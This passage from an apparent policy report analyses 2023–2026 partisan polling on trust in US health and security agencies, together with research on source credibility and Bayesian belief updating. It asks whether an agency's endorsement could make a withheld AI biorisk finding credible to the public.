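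In the weeks after the January change to the vaccine schedule, KFF (2026) asked people who had heard about it how it affected their trust in the health agencies. Of these people, 53% said they trusted the agencies less and 14% said they trusted them more. Among the Democrats in this group, 80% said they trusted them less. These answers probably overstate the effect, because people who oppose a policy will readily agree that it has damaged their trust. About half of adults had heard little or nothing about the change. The nine-point fall among Democrats since September is consistent with a real effect, but it is only just larger than chance could produce, since KFF's figure for each party has a margin of error of six points.

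The same poll asked about independence and reliance on science, two qualities an agency needs to vouch for a finding. Only 34% of adults (41% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans) had at least some confidence in the federal health agencies to act independently, without interference from outside interests. On making decisions based on science instead of officials' personal views, 44% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans had at least some confidence. These partisan gaps are much smaller than those in Gallup's ratings of the security agencies. This agreement would not help a health agency vouch for a withheld finding, because most people in both parties doubt its independence.

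### Which party trusts the CDC more in 2026?

Democrats rated the CDC higher than Republicans did in two of the four 2026 polls that report views of the agency by party, and Republicans rated it higher in the other two. The four are the Gallup and KFF polls, Pew Research Center's *National Park Service, Weather Service, U.S. Postal Service are viewed positively* (2026), and a survey by Harvard and the de Beaumont Foundation, a public-health charity, described in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026).

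| Poll | Dates in 2026 | What counts as a positive answer | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap | People asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | 13–20 January | Trusts the CDC a great deal or a fair amount for reliable vaccine information | 55% | 43% | +12 | 1,426 |
| Harvard and de Beaumont | 19 March–1 April | Trusts the CDC's health recommendations a great deal or somewhat | 34% | 67% | −33 | 2,205 |
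| Gallup | 1–17 September | Says the CDC is doing an excellent or good job | 20% | 32% | −12 | About 600 |
| Pew | 28 September–4 October | Has a favorable opinion of the CDC | 54% | 41% | +13 | 5,062 |

All the party figures include leaners except KFF's, which separate out independents.

Chance could make some of these leads look larger or smaller than they are. Gallup interviewed 1,000 people in September but asked only about 600 of them about the CDC. If about 270 of those lean to each side, the margin of error is roughly seven points for each party's rating and roughly ten for the 12-point Republican lead. KFF's Democratic lead has a margin of error of eight or nine points. Each lead is probably real, though either could be small. But if both polls measured the same opinion, sampling error would be far too small to explain the gap between 20% of Democrats in one and 54% in the other,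 since they were taken within weeks of each other.

Pew asks for people's overall opinion of an agency, while Gallup asks them to rate the job it is doing, a difference GovExec (2025) pointed out when it compared the previous year's polls. Pew's question should produce higher figures, and in 2024 it did so about equally for both parties. The CDC's figure was 13 points higher in Pew's poll than in Gallup's among Democrats (78% and 65%) and 14 points higher among Republicans (33% and 19%). The partisan gap was almost identical, at 45 points in Pew's poll and 46 in Gallup's.

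By 2026 the difference between the two polls had shrunk to nine points among Republicans and grown to 34 among Democrats. Each poll had kept its wording, so the difference in wording must have started to matter more to Democrats. As with the FBI, many Democrats may be rating the current leadership when Gallup asks about "the job being done", while still having some regard for the institution and its staff. Pew found that Democrats view HHS, which Kennedy runs directly, less favorably than Republicans do, which fits this explanation.

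The contrast between KFF and Harvard is harder to explain. Harvard's figure is 21 points lower than KFF's among Democrats and 24 points higher among Republicans. It is unlikely that Harvard's two party figures were swapped by accident. The national total of 50% can't rule out a swap, because it would be about the same either way, but other results point against one. Trust fell by more than 30 points in a year among Black adults, city dwellers and college graduates, groups that lean Democratic, and 86% of Democrats disapproved of what the federal health agencies had done over the past year, compared with 20% of Republicans.

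The two polls reached broadly similar groups of people. Harvard drew its whole sample from the SSRS Opinion Panel, a standing group of randomly recruited adults, and KFF drew 1,028 of its 1,426 respondents from the same panel. The treatment of leaners also can't account for the contrast. If there are two committed Democrats for every leaner, as in the earlier example, and 55% of the committed Democrats trust the CDC, then at least about 37% of the combined group trusts it, even if no leaner does.

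Democratic trust was already falling, but the decline would have had to accelerate suddenly to explain a 21-point difference between polls taken two months apart. KFF had measured a drop of nine points over the previous four months. A decline in Democratic trust also would not explain the Republican figures.

Question wording probably explains part of the contrast. Many Republicans are wary of some vaccines (only 28% told KFF that COVID-19 vaccines are safe for children), so naming vaccines in a question is likely to lower the trust they report. Harvard asked about health recommendations in general, and by then respondents may have thought of the government's new dietary guidelines, which 83% of Republicans supported. The Democratic lead in KFF's polling disappeared when it asked about health information in general. Its polling dashboard, last updated in July 2026, shows that similar shares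 of both parties trust the CDC for such information.

That brings the parties level but leaves most of Harvard's 33-point Republican lead unexplained. Perhaps the word "recommendations" matters, because someone can believe the CDC's data on measles while rejecting the advice that political appointees attach to it. However, KFF also asked about confidence in the federal health agencies to make recommendations on childhood vaccines, and 51% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans had at least some.

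In spring 2025, 92% of Democrats answered Harvard's question positively, 22 points more than KFF found that April. A year later, Harvard's figure was well below KFF's most recent one. If one question were simply easier to answer positively, it would have produced the higher figure both times. Democrats may have understood "the CDC's health recommendations" differently after Kennedy replaced the people who wrote them, but no experiment has compared the two wordings on the same people at the same time.

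The polls agree much more closely on the direction of change. Between 2024 and 2026, the CDC's rating among Democrats fell 45 points in Gallup's polls and 24 in Pew's, while its rating among Republicans rose 13 and 8. Harvard found a 58-point drop among Democrats and a four-point rise among Republicans in a single year. KFF's questions come closest to measuring the trust an attester needs. They show more trust among Democrats than Republicans on vaccines, and no clear difference between the parties on health in general. In both parties, a large minority or a majority is unconvinced.

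Harvard also found that 66% of adults trusted their state health department and 70% trusted their local one, compared with 50% who trusted the CDC. Trust in state departments had fallen from 80% in 2025, and trust in local ones from 82%.

### The FDA

The FDA has never had as good a reputation as the CDC once did. Its highest job rating from Gallup was 46%, in 2017, when the CDC's was 66%. The FDA's rating had fallen to 34% by 2024 and reached a new low of 25% in September 2026, one point below the CDC's.

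Democrats' positive rating of the FDA's work rose from 37% in 2019 to 62% in 2021, during the pandemic, when the agency authorized the vaccines. That was more than twice the increase for the CDC. Democrats' trust in vaccine information from both agencies has since fallen. KFF found that the share who trusted the FDA's information dropped from 86% in 2023 to 67% in April 2025, almost the same fall as for the CDC.

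The partisan flip in job ratings seems to have come earlier for the FDA than for the CDC. Gallup's September 2025 article did not give the FDA's ratings by party, but the results for the other agencies imply that it was, like the CIA, one of the ten that Republicans rated much higher than Democrats did. The gap for the FDA was at most 21 points. In the same poll, Democrats still rated the CDC five points higher than Republicans did.

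Republicans and Democrats trust the FDA about equally for general health information, according to KFF's dashboard, and the same is true of the CDC. The CDC is rated slightly better on independence. In April 2026, almost half of Democrats had some confidence that it could act without outside interference, while no more than four in ten people in either party had that confidence in the FDA. The FDA approves an industry's products, and an agency that reviewed AI companies' models might face a similar suspicion of being too close to the companies.

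### Scientists

The longest record of Americans' confidence in science comes from the General Social Survey, which researchers at the University of Chicago began in the 1970s. Respondents say whether they have a great deal of confidence, only some confidence or hardly any confidence in "the people running" various institutions, including the scientific community.

Sociologist Gordon Gauchat's *Politicization of Science in the Public Sphere* (2012) used the answers from 1974 to 2010 to test three ideas. Trust might have risen as education spread, fallen in all groups as people became alienated from modern institutions, or fallen only among conservatives as science became tied to regulation and political argument. The results fit the last idea best. Conservatives had the most confidence of any ideological group in 1974 and the least in 2010. The share of conservatives with a great deal of confidence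 fell from about 48% to about 35%, while confidence among liberals and moderates changed little. Confidence also fell among educated conservatives, so a lack of schooling doesn't explain the decline well.

Gauchat compared conservatives with liberals, not Republicans with Democrats. In 1974 many conservatives were Democrats. As they moved to the Republican Party over the following decades, the ideological division also became a partisan one.

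In 1975, 72% of Republicans and 67% of Democrats told Gallup they had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in science. When Gallup asked again in 2021, the figures were 45% and 79%. The General Social Survey suggests that much of this change was recent. In 2018, 42% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had a great deal of confidence in the scientific community. By 2021 the figures were 34% and 64%, so the gap had grown from 9 percentage points to 30.

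Gauchat found one group losing trust while the other groups' trust stayed level, but these later data show that Democrats gained trust during the pandemic as Republicans lost it. Part of the change may come from the survey itself, which moved from face-to-face interviews to mostly online ones in 2021. Among all adults, the share with a great deal of confidence fell from a high of 48% in 2021 to 39% in 2022.

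Pew's question about scientists is easier to answer positively, because "a fair amount" of confidence also counts. In spring 2020, 91% of Democrats and 85% of Republicans had at least that much confidence in scientists. By October 2023 the figures had fallen to 86% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans, and in October 2024 they were 88% and 66%. A year later, when Kennedy had been in office for eight months, they were still about nine in ten Democrats and about two-thirds of Republicans.

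Trust in scientists therefore did not move with trust in the agencies, at least through 2025. Democrats' rating of the CDC in Gallup's polls fell 31 points between autumn 2024 and autumn 2025, while their confidence in scientists did not change. Republicans' opinion of the CDC improved, but their confidence in scientists did not rise noticeably. The comparison does not cover the changes of January 2026 or the further fall in Democrats' opinion of the CDC that followed.

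In April 2025, 73% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told KFF that the health agencies were paying too little attention to science when making decisions on vaccines. Republicans and Democrats alike trust their own doctors more than any other source of health information, according to KFF's dashboard.

Scientists outside government might therefore persuade a broader audience of a withheld finding than the CDC or the FDA could. About two-thirds of Republicans have at least a fair amount of confidence in them, though far fewer have a great deal. The role scientists take may matter too. In Pew's 2024 survey, about two-thirds of Democrats wanted them to take an active part in policy debates, while most Republicans wanted them to concentrate on establishing the facts. A panel that reported only whether an AI model had improved people's weapons plans would be closer to what those Republicans want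 than one that also recommended regulation.

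## Why do the parties change places?

In 2024, Democrats viewed all five agencies in the table below more favorably than Republicans did. A year later, Republicans viewed all but the CDC more favorably than Democrats did. The table shows the gap in favorability between the parties for each agency, calculated from Pew Research Center's percentages for each party.

| Agency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Movement, 2024–2026 |
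|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | +27 | +29 | −9 | −24 | 53 points |
| Justice Department | +17 | +22 | −23 | −31 | 53 points |
| Homeland Security | +9 | +16 | −42 | −48 | 64 points |
| HHS | +31 | +35 | −4 | −17 | 52 points |
| CDC | +49 | +45 | +29 | +13 | 32 points |

Between 2024 and 2026 the partisan gap in favorability moved 53 points for the FBI and almost exactly as much for HHS, the CDC's parent department, so the CDC's smaller movement of 32 points is weak evidence that opinion of health agencies is steadier. The CDC's gap moved less mostly because Republicans' favorability toward it rose by only 8 points, compared with 25 for the FBI. Democrats' favorability fell by similar amounts for both, 24 points for the CDC and 28 for the FBI.

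Gallup's job ratings rank the agencies differently. In Gallup's polls, the CDC's gap moved 58 points over the same two years, from +46 to −12, which is more than the FBI's gap moved in Pew's. The Defense Department's gap seems to have moved even more in Gallup's polls, by about 77 points in a single year. Whether security or health agencies look steadier therefore depends on the question and the agencies compared.

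### The president's party

The simplest explanation is that people think better of the government when their own party runs it. Pew's figures fit this well for four of the five agencies. Biden was president throughout 2023 and 2024, and no gap in the table moved by more than 7 points between those years. After Trump replaced him, the gaps for the FBI, the Justice Department, Homeland Security and HHS moved by 38 to 58 points in one year. The next year, with Trump still in office, they moved by 6 to 15 points.

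Earlier changes of president had similar effects. Gallup reports that the parties' ratings shifted the same way during Trump's first presidency and after Biden took office in 2021. In telephone polls up to 2020, Pew Research Center found that each party tended to view the Justice Department and Homeland Security more favorably when it held the presidency, though the gaps between the parties were smaller than they are now.

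Since the 1960s, Republicans and Democrats have each trusted the federal government as a whole more when their own party held the presidency, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Trust in government remains low, with significant partisan shifts* (2025). *Party, Place, and Pocketbooks* (Shin, 2026) reports that under Barack Obama, about 30% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans trusted the government to do what is right at least most of the time. In surveys between May 2025 and March 2026, the Democratic share ranged from 9% to 14%, while the Republican share peaked at 34% and then fell to 27%.

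But the president's party does not explain everything. In Trump's first year as president, Republicans' opinion of the Justice Department improved while their opinion of the FBI worsened. The CDC is another exception, because its partisan gap moved by 16 points in the year the presidency changed hands and by another 16 in the year it did not.

Republicans also view the CDC much less favorably under Trump now than they did in his first term. In 2020, 84% had a positive view of the agency, according to Government Executive's *Americans mostly like federal agencies, but there’s a partisan gap* (2024), compared with 41% in 2026. Since 2020, Pew has moved its polls from the telephone to the web and added a "not sure" option, which lowers the favorable share. But only 12% of Republicans chose "not sure" about the CDC in 2026, and counting all of them as favorable would raise the figure only to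 53%. Republican views of the Justice Department, by contrast, have largely recovered, since the same calculation gives 69%, compared with 76% in 2020.

Opinions of an agency can also change differently from opinions of the president. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans confident in Trump's handling of law enforcement and criminal justice fell from 81% in August 2025 to 72% in October 2026. Yet Republicans' favorability toward the FBI rose by 8 points. The share of Democrats who trusted Trump on healthcare policy was 8% in both years, but Democrats' favorability toward the CDC fell by 15 points.

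Republican opinion of federal agencies has also shifted without a change of president. Chalfant reported that Republican support for Cabinet agencies declined in Gallup's September 2026 poll, while a Republican was still president. At about the same time, Pew found Republican views of the Justice Department and HHS improving, though the two polls ask different questions.

Shin's figures suggest that many people also separate the military from the president. In early 2026, 54% of Democrats had at least some trust in the military and 9% had at least some trust in the presidency, so at least 45% trusted the military but not the presidency.

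### Leaders and conduct

A new president brings new agency heads and new policies, so a poll taken a few months later can't show which of these changes people are reacting to. The dates of later events sometimes help separate them.

Democrats' favorability toward the Justice Department and Homeland Security fell by 27 and 31 points in the first year after the 2024 survey, but by only 1 and 4 in the second. Their favorability toward the CDC fell by 9 points in the first year and 15 in the second. The firing of the CDC's director and the cuts to the childhood vaccine schedule both came after Pew finished its 2025 interviews on 10 August. The larger fall therefore came once Democrats had more to object to, as one would expect if they were judging the agency by its actions.

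The dates may also help explain why Gallup found a much larger fall among Democrats in 2025 than Pew did. Gallup began interviewing in September, after the director had left. But timing can't be the whole reason, because the two polls still differed widely in 2026, when they took place within weeks of each other.

The Justice Department's conduct also helps explain its standing among Republicans. The share of Republicans who viewed it favorably fell from 40% to 33% between 2023 and 2024, while a special counsel was prosecuting Trump over election interference and classified documents. Government Executive notes that House Republicans also voted in June 2024 to hold Attorney General Merrick Garland in contempt of Congress. By August 2025, the prosecutions were over, Trump's appointees ran the department, and the share of Republicans who viewed it favorably had risen by 18 points.

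The CDC is harder to explain in this way. Kennedy replaced its leaders and changed the vaccine advice that many Republicans disliked, but Republican favorability rose from 33% to 40% in the first year and then stopped at 41%, compared with 54% for his own department, HHS. Republicans seem to give Kennedy more credit than they give the agency below him. Pew did not ask for reasons, but they may still be angry about the CDC's conduct during the pandemic even though the people responsible have left, or they may distrust the staff who stayed.

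The Secret Service's ratings show how hard it is to separate these causes. Its rating among Republicans dropped to a record low in 2024, after security lapses allowed a gunman to shoot at Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania. Gallup found a rebound a year later, which might reflect better protection, Trump's return to office or simply the passage of time.

### What people think an agency is for

The Park Service and the Weather Service answer to the same president as the FBI, but they hardly divide the parties. In 2026, 76% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats viewed the Park Service favorably. The figures were 70% and 75% for the Weather Service, and 66% and 71% for the Postal Service. Republicans' favorable view of the Park Service predates Trump's return to office. In 2024, under Biden, it was one of just five agencies out of 16 that more Republicans viewed favorably than unfavorably.

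A change of president seems to matter most for agencies whose work the parties already argue about. The most extreme case is Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which 67% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats viewed favorably in 2026. Republicans also viewed it more favorably than Democrats did in Pew's telephone polls from 2018 to 2020. ICE is part of Homeland Security, which had the largest swing in the table.

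However, ICE also belonged to Homeland Security under Biden, when Democrats had the more favorable view of the department. An agency's legal mission rarely changes with the president, so it can't explain a partisan flip by itself. But the part of the agency's work that people have in mind can change. Someone who had thought of Homeland Security as airport security and disaster relief might have begun to think of it as immigration raids once Trump returned.

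A small partisan gap can reflect low trust in an agency among both parties. In 2026, 38% of both Republicans and Democrats viewed the Internal Revenue Service favorably, and more people in each party viewed it unfavorably. In 2025, Gallup found similarly low ratings in both parties for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the CDC.

The Weather Service is the more useful example for AI biorisk because its scientists warn the public about dangers. But its forecasts are easy to check. Anyone can see the next day whether it rained, and over the years the forecasts build up a record that does not depend on who is president. An agency vouching for a withheld finding would have no such record. Pew's surveys do not test whether the Weather Service's reputation comes from its forecasts being easy to check. If it does, other agencies could not easily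 build the same reputation.

### Could people have changed party instead?

Party averages can also change without anyone changing their mind about an agency. If Democrats who liked the FBI became Republicans, and Republicans who disliked it became Democrats, its rating would rise among Republicans and fall among Democrats while the national figure stayed the same. Pew found something close to this pattern, as the FBI's overall favorability hardly changed between 2024 and 2026.

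Party switching is unlikely to be the main explanation because too many people would have had to switch. In 2024, 37 of every 100 Republicans and 66 of every 100 Democrats liked the FBI. If the parties were the same size, raising the Republican figure to 62 without any change of opinion would require 25 of the Democrats who liked the bureau to become Republicans. About 25 Republicans who did not like it would have to become Democrats to keep the parties equal. That means a quarter of each party would have switched in little more than two years, and party loyalties change much more slowly than that.

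Pew weights its sample so that each party makes up a realistic share of the public. This keeps a poll from including too many Republicans by chance, but it can't show whether the same people were Republicans in the previous poll. People switching parties probably adds a few points to the gaps, especially among leaners, who are less attached to their party. Switching matters more over decades, as it did for the two parties' views of science.

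### Experiments on presidents and politicization

Experiments can separate the effect of a president's name from everything else that happens during a presidency. Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, based one on the EPA's decision to let growers spray citrus crops with antibiotics to fight a plant disease. The EPA defended the spraying as safe under both Trump and Biden, citing the same scientific evidence, so the researchers could truthfully attribute the same arguments to either administration.

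The experiment included 5,566 Democrats recruited online. Two-fifths read about the risks opponents had raised, then a reply from "the EPA under the administration of President Donald Trump", with a photograph of him. Another two-fifths read the same text with Biden's name and photograph. The remaining fifth learned only about the disease and the spraying.

In the Biden group, 28.6% wanted the spraying to remain legal, compared with 21.1% in the Trump group. The Trump group also trusted the EPA's scientific evaluation less. When participants could give part of a $1 bonus to a nonpartisan organization that opposed the spraying, the Trump group gave 39.4% of the bonus and the Biden group gave 34.3%. Naming the EPA in the text instead of a "relevant regulatory agency" made no difference, so a special dislike of the EPA does not explain the result.

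Three days later, participants took a seemingly unrelated survey about grocery stores, in which they could bid for an orange juice gift card. The Trump group valued the card no less than the Biden group did. Distrust of the agency had affected participants' opinions and a small donation, but the researchers found no overall effect on what they would pay for the card.

The president's name lowered support by 7.5 points, far less than the 28-point fall in Democrats' favorability toward the FBI. But the two figures measure different things, and one page of text has much less influence than two years of news. In the group that had read neither the warnings nor the EPA's reply, 46.9% wanted the spraying to stay legal. Support was over 18 points lower among those who read about the possible danger and then read the agency's reply playing it down, even with Biden's name attached. The dispute therefore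 affected these Democrats' support more than the president's name did.

All the participants were Democrats, because the recruitment platform did not have enough Republicans. The experiment can't show whether Republicans would have reacted the same way to Biden's name.

Outside an experiment, people often hear an agency's name and the president's together. Burnitt and colleagues searched American television news transcripts from 2009 to 2024 for mentions of agencies' regulations. In 37% of them, the presidential administration was named within the same 15 seconds. The proportion was similar for Fox, CNN and MSNBC.

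Other experiments have varied what people read about how an agency makes decisions. Feinstein (2024), in *Legitimizing Agencies*, gave more than 9,000 people short accounts of decisions on payday loans, truckers' working hours or air pollution, and asked how legitimate each decision was. Randomly chosen groups also read a passage about the role of expert civil servants, the public or the White House. Passages about experts protected from political influence made the decisions seem modestly more legitimate. Passages about White House involvement had no consistent effect, and those about public participation may have helped a little.

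These results are compatible with those of Burnitt and colleagues. Feinstein tested whether people object to a president taking part, while Burnitt and colleagues tested whether they object to a president from the other party. Someone can accept presidential control in principle and still distrust an agency under a president they dislike. Legitimacy also differs from belief, since a person may agree that an agency had the right to make a decision and still think it got the science wrong.

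Rogowski (2020), in *The Administrative Presidency and Public Trust in Bureaucracy*, studied how presidents' management of agencies affects public confidence in them. In survey experiments on a national sample, telling people that an agency had lost expertise significantly reduced their confidence in it. If people had reacted to the CDC's loss of staff in the same way, confidence in the agency should have fallen in both parties, but in Pew's polls it fell only among Democrats.

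Republicans may not have seen the departures as a loss. Moynihan, in *Trump has polarized how the public views politicization*, writes that most people still oppose letting politicians dismiss public employees for any reason, but that a growing number, mostly Republicans, support it. Someone who thinks an agency's staff were biased could see their removal as an improvement, so the same firings could lower one party's trust in the agency without lowering the other's.

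### More than an exchange of places

Gallup's 2025 agency ratings differed from those in 2019, when Trump was also president, so the parties do not simply exchange places whenever the presidency changes hands. Democrats rated every agency covered by both polls lower than in 2019, and Republicans rated only Homeland Security higher.

The CDC is the best example. Between 2019 and 2026, its rating in Gallup's polls dropped by about 40 points in each party. The partisan gap doesn't show this drop because it was almost the same in both years.

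Republicans' rating fell during the pandemic and has only partly recovered, while Democrats' fell after Trump returned to office. If each party loses more trust when it is out of power than it regains when it returns to power, an agency can end up with little support from either.

Pew's figures, which cover a shorter period, also show some overall decline. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of all adults with a favorable view fell for each of the five agencies in the table, from a 3-point drop for the FBI and the Justice Department to an 8-point drop for the CDC. The FBI's favorability rose among Republicans by about as much as it fell among Democrats, while the CDC's fell three times as much among Democrats as it rose among Republicans.

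### An attester's changing audience

If an agency endorses a finding on AI biorisk today, different people may trust that agency by the time the finding is needed. In October 2026, 57% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats were confident that Trump would make good decisions on AI policy. An agency that people associate with him on AI could therefore start with a large partisan gap in trust, which might reverse under the next president.

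Suppose the FBI had vouched for a withheld finding in July 2024 and again in October 2026, with exactly the same evidence. About half the public would have had a favorable view of the bureau each time, but the share would have fallen from 66% to 38% among Democrats and risen from 37% to 62% among Republicans. A favorable view of the FBI is not the same as belief in what it says about an AI model, so the change in belief might be smaller. But anyone who picked the bureau in July 2024 because Democrats liked it would have found thirteen months later that Republicans liked it more than Democrats did.

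## How far can an agency's word move people who cannot see the evidence?

People find the same words more or less convincing depending on who they think wrote them, which psychologists call source credibility. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) tested this effect on Yale students, who read a booklet of four articles on current controversies. One article discussed whether engineers could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some students read a version attributed to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, while others read the same text attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In a survey five days earlier, 94% of the students had called Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% had said so of *Pravda*.

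The main comparison covered 61 students and 244 article readings. The net share of opinions that moved towards the author's position was 23.0% when the article carried a trusted name and 6.6% when it carried a distrusted one. The submarine article had the largest difference, with a net 36% when it was attributed to Oppenheimer and zero when it was attributed to *Pravda*. On the future of movie theaters, a gossip columnist changed slightly more opinions than *Fortune* magazine, but only about 30 students read each version, so the difference could be due to chance.

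The students answered about as many factual questions correctly whether or not they trusted the source. Four weeks later, the difference in opinion had disappeared, because agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4. Hovland and Weiss thought the students had stopped connecting what they had read with its source, so they remembered some of the argument without the reason to reject it.

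When an agency withholds its evidence, people have much less to remember. The students had a whole article of facts to weigh, while the public gets only a conclusion and the name of an agency, so whether people believe the finding depends almost entirely on the agency's credibility. News coverage of the finding is also likely to mention the agency again, and Hovland and Weiss expected that reminding people of a distrusted source would bring their resistance back.

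### Knowledge, interests and the cost of lying

Political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins modeled when a listener has reason to believe a speaker she doesn't know. The model first appeared in a 1998 book, and Lupia (2004) sets it out in *The Democratic Dilemma*. A listener has to choose between two options without knowing which is better for her. A speaker, who may lie, advises her. She is unsure whether he knows the answer and whether he wants the same outcome as she does.

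A speaker who knows the answer tells the truth if he shares the listener's interests and lies if his interests conflict with hers. One who doesn't know says whatever he thinks will get him the outcome he wants. Lupia proves that the speaker can persuade the listener only if she thinks he is more likely to share her interests than to oppose them, and that he might know the answer. Because persuasion depends on her beliefs about the speaker, an honest, expert agency can't persuade people who think its interests conflict with theirs, though a fraud can persuade them if they think he is an expert who shares their interests.

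A listener may believe a speaker who doesn't share his interests if he expects someone to check the claim or punish the speaker for lying. Seeing the speaker go to some expense to speak can also help. A review of *The Democratic Dilemma* gives the example of jurors, who believe witnesses they have never met. Lawyers cross-examine those witnesses, who can be prosecuted for perjury.

Lupia and McCubbins tested the model with a game in which players earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. Another player advised them, and hidden die rolls determined whether the adviser knew the result and whether he profited when the player he advised was right or when that player was wrong. In some rounds, advisers faced a penalty for lying or a chance that the truth would come out. Lupia reports that in a range of such experiments, people could choose well without detailed information.

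In a telephone survey of 1,464 people, most respondents heard that a talk-show host, either the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending money on prisons. They then gave their own view of the spending and said how much they thought the host knew about it and how often they agreed with him. Lupia concluded that perceived knowledge and trust were the basic influences, and that the effect of a shared ideology depended on them. But the questions about the host came last, so some people may have rated him by whether they liked his position on prisons.

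Checking is the hardest of these pressures to apply when the evidence is withheld, because the public cannot question an agency about evidence it has not seen. Someone with access, such as a congressional committee or a second laboratory testing the same model, would have to do the checking, and listeners would have to expect them to speak up. Penalties can also discourage honesty if officials think they will lose their jobs for telling an unwelcome truth that contradicts the president.

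### How much should a confirmation change a listener's mind?

Bayes' rule, a result in probability theory, gives the size of the change. It uses odds instead of percentages. Someone who thinks a claim is 30% likely gives it odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. When an agency makes a statement about the claim, she multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier the statement is, in her opinion, if the claim is true than if it is false:

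posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are her odds before the statement, and the posterior odds are her odds after it. Dividing the posterior odds by one plus the posterior odds turns them back into a probability.

Suppose a developer finds that an AI model gives substantial uplift but withholds the finding, and an agency examines it and confirms it. Anna, Ben and Carla all thought beforehand that the finding was 30% likely to be true, but they have different opinions of the agency.

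| Listener | Chance the agency would confirm a true finding | Chance it would confirm a false one | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 66% |
| Ben | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 34% |
| Carla | 60% | 75% | 0.8 | 26% |

Anna's odds rise from 0.43 to about 1.93 (0.43 × 4.5), which is a probability of 66% (1.93 / 2.93). Ben agrees with her about how likely the agency is to confirm a true finding, but he hardly changes his mind because he thinks it would probably confirm a false one too. Carla suspects the agency of hiding real dangers that embarrass it and endorsing weak claims that suit it, so its confirmation makes her less sure that the finding is true.

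General trust in an agency is a poor guide to these ratios. Ben may like the agency as much as Anna does. He may even admire it for taking every threat seriously, which is also why he learns so little from one more warning. A Republican who rates the FBI highly because it serves the president's priorities could react like Ben if he thinks the president wants the finding confirmed. A Democrat who disapproves of the FBI's current work but trusts its scientists not to endorse a bad laboratory result would react more like Anna. The pollsters cited in the earlier sections didn't ask what an agency would say if a claim were false, so their results can't distinguish between these people.

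An agency can also confirm a false finding by mistake, so Anna's 20% has to cover incompetence as well as dishonesty. People might therefore assign a low ratio to an agency with no experience testing AI models, even if they think it is completely honest.

The two conditions in Lupia's model both affect the ratio. A listener who is sure that the speaker knows the answer, and 70% sure that he shares her interests, should use a ratio of 70 to 30, or 2.3. That raises her belief in the finding from 30% to 50%. If she thinks there is only a 50% chance that he knows, and that he would confirm the finding anyway if he didn't, the ratio drops to 1.3 and her belief rises only to 36%. If she thinks shared and conflicting interests are equally likely, the ratio is 1 and her belief does not change.

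People also learn from an agency's refusal to confirm a finding, if they know the agency examined it and was free to publish. Anna's confidence in the finding would drop from 30% to 5%, and Ben's to 15%. Carla's would rise to 41% because she would suspect a cover-up. When a government has told an agency not to publish, as the White House reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing center, people learn very little from the agency's silence because they would expect it whether or not the finding was true.

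Starting opinions matter too. Someone who shared Anna's view of the agency but began at 5% would reach only 19%, while someone who began at 60% would reach 87%. Hovland and Weiss found a similar influence in their students' judgments. Among students who already agreed with an article, 72% thought the facts justified its conclusion when it carried a trusted name, and 51% when it carried a distrusted one. Among those who had disagreed or had no opinion, the figures were 50% and 37%. The students' earlier opinions made about as much difference as the name on the article.

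Bayes' rule describes how a listener should revise her beliefs given her opinion of the agency, but it doesn't ensure that she formed that opinion sensibly. In *Epistemic spillovers* (2018), participants had repeated chances to learn about other people's politics and how well those people sorted geometric shapes. They then chose whom to ask for advice on a shape-sorting task with a financial incentive. Participants wrongly concluded that people who shared their politics were better at sorting shapes, and were more influenced by those people even when they had good reason not to be. The result held in two separate samples.

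Partisan feeling can therefore affect a likelihood ratio even when the question has nothing to do with politics, although the participants were judging individuals, not agencies. Polls of general trust are somewhat useful here after all, since people who dislike an agency's leaders may also underrate its virologists, but the polls don't measure by how much.

### Confirming a danger and denying one

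An agency's apparent interests affect how far each of its possible answers moves a listener. Suppose the agency must say either that a model gives dangerous help or that it does not, and that two listeners again start at 30%. One thinks the agency understates dangers, perhaps because the president wants AI companies to grow quickly. The other thinks it exaggerates them to win money and powers.

| What the listener thinks of the agency | Chance it would confirm a real danger | Chance it would confirm a false one | Belief after it confirms the danger | Belief after it denies the danger |
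|---|---|---|---|---|
| It plays dangers down | 50% | 5% | 81% | 18% |
| It plays dangers up | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |

A confirmation is much more convincing to the listener who expects the agency to play dangers down. She thinks it would stay quiet about half of all real dangers but would almost never announce a false one. This is why a statement against a speaker's apparent interest carries extra weight. A denial from the same agency barely reassures her, because she expected one. The listener who suspects the agency of exaggerating learns little from a confirmation and a lot from a denial.

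An agency can therefore convince one group that a danger is real and another that it is not, without anyone changing their opinion of the agency. Critics who fear that political staff will mute the testing center's findings to suit the technology industry have good reason to take a warning from the center very seriously, but little reason to accept an all-clear. People who believe that security agencies depend on public fear have more reason to accept an all-clear from one of them than from an agency they consider complacent.

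The argument depends on listeners agreeing about what is in the speaker's interest. People who suspect a developer of advertising when it warns about its own model would treat the warning much as Ben treats the agency's confirmation.

### Would a joint statement reach both parties?

A joint statement by a security agency and a health agency seems like a natural response when people trust different agencies. Suppose Anna gives the security agency a ratio of 4.5 and the health agency 1.2, and Ben does the reverse. If the security agency spoke alone, Anna would end up 66% confident in its claim and Ben 34%. If the health agency spoke alone, the figures would be reversed.

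When both agencies confirm the finding and their judgments are independent, each listener multiplies the two ratios to get 5.4, and Anna and Ben both reach 70%. For Anna, this is only four points more than the security agency would have achieved alone. The benefit of the joint statement is that it brings Ben to the same level of belief as Anna.

Two agencies' answers are independent here only if, whether a listener assumes the finding is true or false, hearing one answer does not change what she expects the other to be. Agencies that report to the same president may not meet this condition.

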